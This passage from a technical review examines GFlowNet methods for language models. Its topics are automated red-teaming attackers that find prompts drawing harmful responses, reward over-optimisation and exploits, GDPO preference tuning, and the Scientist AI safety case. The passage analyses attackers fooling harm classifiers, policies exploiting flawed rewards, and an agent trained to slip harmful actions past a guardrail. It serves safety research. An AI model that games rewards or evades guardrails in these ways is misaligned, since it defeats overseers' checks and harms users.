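Likelihood training gives every saved prompt equal weight, however far its scores exceed the thresholds. The final attacker is therefore no longer trained to sample in proportion to R. Its target is closer to that of MARA, the method described earlier that makes all sufficiently good responses equally likely. The GFlowNet's role is to find the prompts. Against Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, this first stage collected 9,021 prompts, while PPO with a novelty bonus collected none. The second stage took about two hours, compared with almost 42 for the first.

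### Success, variety and transfer

Lee and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma 2B and then tried 1,024 prompts from each on other models. The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful response.

| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with example requests | 18.3 | 8.1 | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| REINFORCE | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 90.8 |
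| PPO with novelty bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 43.6 |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2 | 27.4 | 52.0 | 66.6 |

REINFORCE scores highest on Gemma and Mistral but fails completely on the Llama models, as we would expect from an attacker with essentially one prompt. The two-stage attacker is less successful on Gemma but far more useful elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues measure variety by converting each prompt to an embedding and averaging the cosine distance between pairs. Against Llama 2, 62.7% of the two-stage attacker's prompts succeeded, with an average distance of 0.68. PPO with the novelty bonus reached a higher distance of 0.85, but none of its prompts succeeded, so distance means little without the success rate.

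These results are weaker evidence against reinforcement learning in general. The REINFORCE run also had a KL penalty, so its target had the same general form as the GFlowNet's. Its collapse could have come from the strength of that penalty or from the lack of a replay buffer. PPO's complete failure is probably also specific to this setup, since a similar method succeeded with 37% of its prompts in another team's later comparison.

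### What tuning on the prompts protects against

The more important test is whether training on the collected prompts makes a model safer. Lee and colleagues had Gemma 2B write refusals to 1,024 prompts from each attacker, fine-tuned a separate copy on each set, and tested every copy against the attackers. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

| Prompts used for tuning | Attacker prompted with examples | GFlowNet, first stage only | GFlowNet, both stages |
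|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 11.6 | 85.2 |
| Prompted with examples | 15.2 | 10.8 | 82.5 |
| REINFORCE | 17.2 | 11.1 | 81.1 |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 17.7 | 11.1 | 88.1 |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 1.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |

Only the prompts from the two-stage attacker gave substantial protection. This protection extended to prompts from the example-based attacker, but those were not entirely new, because that attacker's examples came from the same public datasets that Lee and colleagues used to prepare the GPT-2 attacker.

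The paper's data are uninformative about robustness to other reinforcement-learning attackers, which its abstract emphasises. PPO's prompts had already failed against the untuned model, and REINFORCE's prompts failed against every tuned copy, whichever set it was tuned on.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more successful prompts. About 870 of the two-stage attacker's 1,024 prompts drew harmful responses from the untuned model, compared with about 120 from the first stage alone. A model learns little from safety tuning on prompts it already refuses. The REINFORCE set shows that successful prompts without variety don't help much, but measuring how much variety adds would require sets with equal numbers of successful prompts.

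Tuning changed scores on six general benchmarks by at most about one percentage point. Those benchmarks cover knowledge and reasoning, so they do not test whether the tuned model now refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Tuning the model during the search

In a follow-up to the original work, *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that GFlowNet attackers still concentrate on weaknesses that are easy to find. To counter this, they train the tested model after each round to refuse the prompts found so far, which removes the reward for finding them again. They then reset the attacker, empty its buffer and start another round. At the end, they combine the prompts from all rounds into one dataset. The variety of the prompts levelled off after about five rounds, and the extra tuning added 6% to the training time.

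Four small models were tuned separately on each method's prompts. Their average defence rate, the share of prompts from all the methods that did not draw a harmful response, rose from 39.6% without tuning to 81.5% with REINFORCE's prompts, 91.0% with the two-stage GFlowNet's and 99.7% with the new method's.

Against a model tuned on the GFlowNet's prompts, 31.28% of the new method's prompts worked, while 0.07% of the GFlowNet's prompts worked against a model tuned on the new method's. The relative gain of more than 400 times that Yun and colleagues report is very uncertain, because 0.07% of 1,024 prompts is less than one prompt. The 31% is more informative, because it shows how vulnerable a model can remain after being tuned on one GFlowNet's prompts.

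They also used prompts collected against a model with 1.5 billion parameters to tune nine other models with up to 70 billion. Across the nine, the published defence rates average 98.6% for the new method, 76.6% for the GFlowNet and 75.3% for prompts written from a few examples. The GFlowNet's large advantage over the few-example prompts on the original model therefore almost disappeared on the others, and most of the improvement came from tuning during the search.

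Even the highest defence rates come from tests against attackers trained before the final tuning. A new attacker trained against the finished model would probably be a harder test, since new attackers kept finding different prompts after each earlier round of tuning.

### Changing the target

An independent team, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, changed the loss and the reward instead. Their loss compares two prompts at a time:

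L(q₁, q₂) = ( log[ π(q₁)/π(q₂) ] − log[ R(q₁)/R(q₂) ] )²

Z cancels, as it does in direct preference optimisation. This loss, averaged over every pair in a batch, is twice the variance of log π − log R. It therefore equals, up to a constant factor, the trajectory-balance loss that Bartoldson and colleagues had already used, which replaces log Z with a batch average.

Kwon and colleagues also skip pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be mostly noise. As a result, training never directly compares two equally good prompts, even if the attacker writes one of them too often. Training can still correct the imbalance by comparing both with a prompt that has a different reward.

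The change to the reward matters more. Multiplying the reward by the reference model's probability confines the attacker to text that this model already favours. Kwon and colleagues replace that factor with a threshold on the prompt's least likely tokens, so a prompt that passes gets no extra reward for being more likely. They counted groups of similar successful prompts among 1,024 samples.

| Fluency term in the reward | Trajectory balance with learned Z | Pairwise loss |
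|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Threshold on the whole prompt's probability | 65 | 78 |
| Threshold on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Without a fluency term, training with either loss produced gibberish that the classifier scored as somewhat harmful. Replacing the reference probability with a threshold, with the same loss, raised the count from 14 to at least 65. Changing the loss raised it by a much smaller factor. The narrow target therefore caused most of the lack of variety, which agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument about KL penalties.

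In the main comparison, PPO found 3 groups of successful prompts, the earlier GFlowNet found about 18, and the full new method found 134, all with success rates above 90%. The earlier GFlowNet apparently lacked the second stage of likelihood training, which was designed to increase variety. After Kwon and colleagues tuned the tested model on the earlier GFlowNet's prompts, 22.5% of the new method's prompts still worked. Only 0.03% of the earlier GFlowNet's prompts worked against a model tuned on the new method's prompts.

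Liu and colleagues report that GFlowRL, which also avoids a learned Z, had higher average success rates than the best earlier multi-turn attacker on two standard sets of harmful requests. They also report that FlowRL failed to converge.

### Trading variety for speed

Bartoldson and colleagues applied their asynchronous system to the first stage of the original method. In this system, searchers fill a shared buffer while a trainer updates the policy. The GPU hours in the table are the number of GPUs multiplied by the training time.

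| Attacker | Training | GPUs | Hours | GPU hours | Cosine distance | Harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Synchronous | 1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 0.65 | 96.6 |
| GPT-2 | Asynchronous | 4 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 0.42 | 94.5 |
| GPT-2 | Asynchronous | 64 | 2.9 | 186 | 0.49 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Synchronous | 1 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 0.32 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Asynchronous | 8 | 5.7 | 45.6 | 0.35 | 98.1 |

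The GPT-2 attacker trained seven times faster, but its prompts were much less varied, and even using 64 processors restored only part of the lost variety. Since safety tuning needs varied prompts, the faster run may well be the worse choice. The Llama attacker's prompts stayed just as varied, but it trained faster only because it used more processors, and its total GPU time rose.

The loss of variety may come from a lower β rather than from asynchrony. Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 0.05 for their GPT-2 runs, while Lee and colleagues list 0.1 for theirs. Halving β squares the harm factor in the reward, which sharpens the target distribution and would by itself tend to reduce variety.

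### What the scores measure

All these success rates depend on a classifier's definition of harm. When Lee and colleagues trained an attacker with a hate-speech classifier, it learned to write prompts that the classifier scored as highly harmful even though Llama 2 had refused them. Llama-Guard, a classifier designed for conversations, gave the same exchanges scores near zero. For safety-tuned models, they therefore used Llama-Guard both to train the attackers and to judge the results, so an attacker that exploits Llama-Guard's mistakes still counts as successful. Some of the published examples with high harm scores are barely coherent or describe nothing dangerous. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real harm is often subjective and depends on where people use the model.

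Embedding distance is a rough measure of variety. An attacker that alternated between two prompts with a cosine distance of 1 would have an average distance of 0.5, higher than the 0.42 of the fast GPT-2 run. Yun and colleagues found that prompts could have a high average distance and still fall into only a few categories of harm. They propose measuring distance between categories instead, but this ignores variety within a category and again relies on the classifier. Kwon and colleagues' count of groups depends on how similar two prompts must be to be placed in the same group.

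Most of the tested models are also old. The newest that Lee and colleagues tested was Llama 3.1. Their test on a proprietary model used GPT-4o, and 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama 2 succeeded. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o both date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

Kwon and colleagues tried their prompts on newer models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B. They list the success rate on that model as 0.51%, but this must be a fraction, meaning 51%, because 0.51% of 1,024 prompts is about five, too few to form the 90 distinct groups they report. Prompts written from a few examples succeeded only 9% of the time on the same model but still formed 78 groups, so the much higher success rate brought only slightly more variety.

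## Flawed rewards, preference tuning and the safety claims

Red-teaming classifiers sometimes score harmless or meaningless text as harmful, and attackers learn to write such text. Any reward that stands in for something harder to measure carries the same risk. In reward over-optimisation, the measured reward keeps rising while the quality developers want falls. One argument for GFlowNets is that they should suffer less from this, because they sample outputs in proportion to reward rather than only those with the highest score.

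The GFlowNet target distribution might offer some protection against a flawed reward, for two reasons. It spreads probability over many responses, so a single response with a mistakenly high score is unlikely to receive all of it. It also includes the reference model's probability, which makes text that the reference model rarely generates less likely. But reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same target, so a wrong reward distorts the target of both methods in the same way.

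### An exploit among the three responses

In the three-response example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose C is now an exploit, a worthless response that a faulty reward model scores at 2. A still scores 0, and B, the only good answer, scores 1. At β = 0.5 the weights are 0.7, 1.48 and 5.46, so C's target probability is about 0.71. It was 0.25 when C was a correct answer that scored 1.

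| β | A (wrong) | B (good) | C (exploit) | Average measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The measured reward rises as β falls, but the probability of the good answer peaks at 0.27 near β = 1, and by β = 0.5 it is lower than before training. Even a perfectly trained GFlowNet would show this over-optimisation, because every row is the exact target it would reach.

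Proportional sampling does better here than maximising the reward without a penalty, which would always produce C. At β = 0.5, ten samples contain at least one B about 88% of the time, so a person or a more accurate checker could find the good answer. Drug laboratories test whole batches of candidates, but a chatbot usually gives each user one response with no further check, so 71% of users would get the exploit.

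The reference model protects against exploits only up to a certain score advantage. Suppose exploits have a total probability ε under the reference model and score Δ higher than ordinary responses. They outweigh the ordinary responses once Δ/β exceeds log(1/ε). If the reference model produces exploits once in a million responses, log(1/ε) is about 13.8, so at β = 0.1 a score advantage of 1.4 is enough. Because ε counts every wording of an exploit, a policy could produce a thousand versions of the same trick and still look diverse. The reference model also gives little protection against errors that are common in ordinary text, such as flattery or confident mistakes.

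### When the error has a heavy tail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what a KL penalty guarantees when the measured reward is the true quality V plus an error X. The most favourable case is an error independent of quality. The target's factor then splits in two:

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β)

The second factor has the same average at every level of quality, so the target has the same distribution of true quality as it would with a perfect reward, provided that the average of exp(X/β) is finite. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, average true quality grows without bound as β shrinks. The three-response example turns out badly because its error falls entirely on a worthless response and so isn't independent of quality.

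An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

For example, suppose the reference model produces a response scoring above t with probability 1/t³. A second policy is the same except that once in 100,000 responses it writes one scoring above a million. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, but the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.0003. The other 99,999 responses are as good as before, so true quality hardly changes. If the probability fell as e^−t instead, gaining 10 in this way would require a KL divergence of nearly 10.

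Kwa and colleagues do not discuss GFlowNets, but their result has a direct consequence for GFlowNet training. If the reward is heavy-tailed, Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, is infinite at every β, so there is no target distribution to sample from and no correct log Z for trajectory balance to learn. Real models write texts of limited length, so Z is finite in practice, but the most extreme reward errors can dominate it.

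The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also show that changing the optimisation method doesn't remove the problem. If a program keeps only the responses that score above a threshold, and the error has a heavy enough tail compared with true quality, the average quality of the kept responses returns to the reference model's level as the threshold rises.

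A bounded reward prevents this failure, so a checker that returns 0 or 1 avoids it. Ordinary over-optimisation can still occur, as it does in the three-response example, where no reward exceeds 2. Bounding a reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore very large gains and losses if its reward were clipped.

In a test of the tails of real reward models, the Starling 7B reward model scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normal, which means light tails. But a sample of this size gives little evidence about exploits much rarer than one in 16,000, and a small β can make those common.

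They therefore also searched directly for high-scoring strings of tokens. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The string's log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340, so it could make up a noticeable share of the target only if β were below about 0.002.

That margin shrinks if the loss divides log-probabilities by length, as FlowRL's does. At 133 tokens, the length used in this search, FlowRL's β of 1/15 acts like 1/2,000. With a reward on Starling's scale, the exact target would then favour the nonsense string over ordinary text. FlowRL trained on checkable answers with rescaled rewards, and no one has observed this failure, but it is a risk when using the loss with a learned reward model.

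Over-optimisation also occurs without heavy tails. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that true quality eventually fell as optimising a learned reward moved policies further from the reference model. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the reward's errors depend on true quality, because the features that inflate the measured score are often undesirable in themselves. The KL penalty can't prevent this, and the GFlowNet loss has the same target distribution.

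### What the training runs show

Methods with the same target can still behave differently before they reach it. A direct test would be to train one policy with a GFlowNet loss and another with a KL-penalised policy gradient, using the same flawed reward and the same β, then score both policies with a more accurate reward. None of the experiments described so far does this.

The most closely related results give no sign that GFlowNets offer special protection against flawed rewards. REINFORCE with the correct reward matched its target as accurately as relative trajectory balance, and PPO did as well as trajectory balance on Reddit summaries at a similar distance from the reference model. In red-teaming, GFlowNet attackers fooled their classifiers, which is direct evidence that GFlowNets can exploit flawed rewards.

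In the arithmetic experiment, PPO learned spurious solutions and the GFlowNet didn't, which seems to be evidence against this. But only the GFlowNet started with worked examples, and good demonstrations can keep training close to valid solutions regardless of which loss is used.

Off-policy training can also make over-optimisation worse. An on-policy run cannot learn an exploit that it never samples, but GFlowNet training often adds random exploration and a buffer that favours high rewards. The exploration helps it find rare good responses but will also find rare exploits, which the buffer will then replay many times. A slow method may look robust only because it hasn't yet reached its flawed target, so a fair test would compare policies at equal distance from the reference model as well as at equal β.

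### Preference tuning with GDPO

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward model by minimising

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap between the two terms widens, however large the gap already is. If a label reflects one person's bias, DPO can therefore push the probabilities of the two responses much further apart than one judgement justifies.

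*GDPO* (Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim, 2024) uses a GFlowNet loss instead. Like DPO, it learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates no text during training, but it gives each response its own reward and fits the policy to that reward with a squared error. It uses the detailed-balance loss with Hu and colleagues' formula for the flow through a prefix.

The log reward at token k has three parts:

log R_k = log π_ref(y_k | x, y_<k) + π_ref(stop | x, y_≤k)^(1/γ) + preference term

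The first part is the reference model's log-probability of the latest token. The second favours stopping where the reference model would. Kwon and colleagues found values of γ up to 0.5 helpful. The preference term, (1/α) log p, applies only at the end of the response. Here p is 1 for a preferred response and 0 for a rejected one, and a smaller α strengthens the signal. Since log 0 is minus infinity, the program presumably replaces the zero with a small positive number.

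If we add up the detailed-balance conditions along a response using the reward as printed, all the rewards cancel except those at the first and last tokens. An exact solution would therefore barely depend on the reference model's probabilities for the tokens in between, whereas the usual target multiplies all of them. The policy's fluency would have to come from its starting weights and the responses in the dataset. If the code follows the printed formula, GDPO's diversity comes partly from weakening the prior that should make implausible answers unlikely.

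Kwon and colleagues trained OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on dialogues and Reddit summaries. The win rate in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's dialogue response to the dataset's reference answer. Diversity is again the average distance between embeddings.

| Method | Temperature | Win rate (± standard error) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
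| DPO | 1.0 | 51.8 ± 1.9 | 35.3 |
| DPO | 1.2 | 46.7 ± 1.8 | 42.8 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 20.6 ± 13.2 | 50.8 |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 43.7 ± 9.0 | 69.0 |

Raising DPO's temperature didn't make it match GDPO's combination of diversity and quality. At 1.2, DPO had a similar win rate but much lower diversity. However, GDPO's win rate is so uncertain that it could plausibly be well above or below DPO's. On summaries, GDPO did worse than several other methods. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the task's need for consistency.

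Supervised fine-tuning is a more informative comparison for diversity. It scored 54.6 at temperature 1.0, higher than DPO at any temperature in the table, so much of the gap between GDPO and DPO reflects variety that supervised fine-tuning already had and DPO lost. GDPO scored 14.4 points higher than supervised fine-tuning at temperature 1.0, but only 2.8 points higher at 0.8 and 2.0 at 0.6. Lowering the temperature mainly makes unlikely tokens rarer, so much of GDPO's extra variety seems to come from those tokens.

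A published example shows why the diversity score should be interpreted carefully. When a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better, GDPO's responses score 69.3 for diversity and 68.0 is the score for ORPO, another preference-tuning method. One of the ORPO responses congratulates the user on finding something that makes them feel good.

These experiments don't test resistance to flawed rewards, because Kwon and colleagues didn't vary the errors in the labels or track true quality as the policy moved away from the reference model. The methods also don't share a common β, because α and γ play different roles in GDPO's reward. Kwon and colleagues note that sampling according to a reward can still give biased outputs.

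### Scientist AI

A more ambitious approach to safety is to give models no reward for pleasing people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. It could help with research or act as a guardrail on AI agents. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the first GFlowNet papers, is developing the idea at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal that he co-leads.

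*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety case for the predictor at the centre of this system. Before training, a program would rewrite ordinary text as records of who said what. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become the fact that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ made this claim in 2025. The predictor could then learn from the claim without treating it as true or learning to imitate it.

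The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. It starts from a broad prior over causal models of the world, favouring those with short descriptions, and reweights each model by how well it explains the data. A second network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for the evidence, and the predictor can average over these proposals. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount.

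Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. This requirement, which they call consequence invariance, rules out training on human approval. The predictor may forecast what would happen if someone released its answer, but training must not make it more likely to give that answer because the outcome is desirable.

The safety argument therefore depends on what the reward is, as well as on sampling in proportion to it. The argument doesn't cover a GFlowNet trained on preference labels or a harm classifier's scores. It also doesn't cover one whose prior is an ordinary language model, because that model learned by imitating people. LawZero's predictor would not start from a pretrained language model.

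### What Scientist AI needs from GFlowNets

Hu and colleagues trained language models to sample explanations from a posterior, and Bengio and colleagues cite that work when they compare the Explainer's proposals to chains of thought. They also cite a 2022 GFlowNet by Deleu and colleagues, which samples possible network structures given data, as an early implementation. The argument Bengio and colleagues make requires a training loss whose only minimum is the posterior, but methods other than GFlowNets could provide one.

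Trajectory balance has such a minimum in theory, provided that the samples cover every explanation that matters. Poor coverage would be especially dangerous here. If the posterior gives a 5% probability to an explanation under which an action is harmful, but the Explainer never generates that explanation, the guardrail may report almost no risk. A method that keeps sampling less likely explanations would therefore be valuable. GFlowNets are meant to do this, but the language-model experiments provide little evidence that they can at this scale.

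Much of the system remains to be built. Bengio and colleagues specify what rewriting the training data must achieve but give no complete algorithm for doing it. They report no results from a trained predictor and leave empirical tests of their assumptions to future work. LawZero says on its research page that it is building towards Scientist AI. The experiments listed there test whether existing language models can detect changes to their own internal activations.

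### The safety bound and its critics

The main theorem addresses the worry that training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident before it reaches the posterior. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors into bands with similar training loss and prove that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability is at most one in ten thousand.

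The proof is short, but showing that C and R are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. For instance, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 turns for each of 100 users. If each error had probability 0.01, independently of the others, the probability of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure does, and a network uses the same weights for every query. A single blind spot for one kind of manipulation could cause all 10,000 errors, and their probability would then be closer to the probability of the blind spot. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors within a band, which could refute a claim that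 R is small but couldn't prove it.

The safety case also assumes that the posterior itself reflects the relevant dangers. The case doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by limited data, adversarial queries or larger systems that act on the predictor's answers. A network might also encode beliefs that it can't express in words, a problem that Bengio and colleagues say they only partly solve.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states most of these limits for a general audience. It also says that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", a stronger claim than the theorem supports. A perfectly accurate predictor would have no hidden aims, but someone could still misuse its answers, and a cautious guardrail would block some useful answers.

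*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that the proposal lacks a thorough account of the consequences of success and would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. It also argues that the method for building Scientist AI would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons.

Bengio and colleagues concede part of both points. Their guarantees do not cover agents built around the predictor, which LawZero says it is now researching. They also accept that exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable, and their accuracy claims hold only as data and computing power grow without limit.

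Over-optimisation could return once an agent tries to get past the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, and its errors are independent. An agent that tries a thousand different harmful actions then has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Training the agent to pass the guardrail would make this search more efficient, as training an attacker does in red-teaming. This pressure comes from the agent, so keeping consequences out of the predictor's training doesn't remove it.
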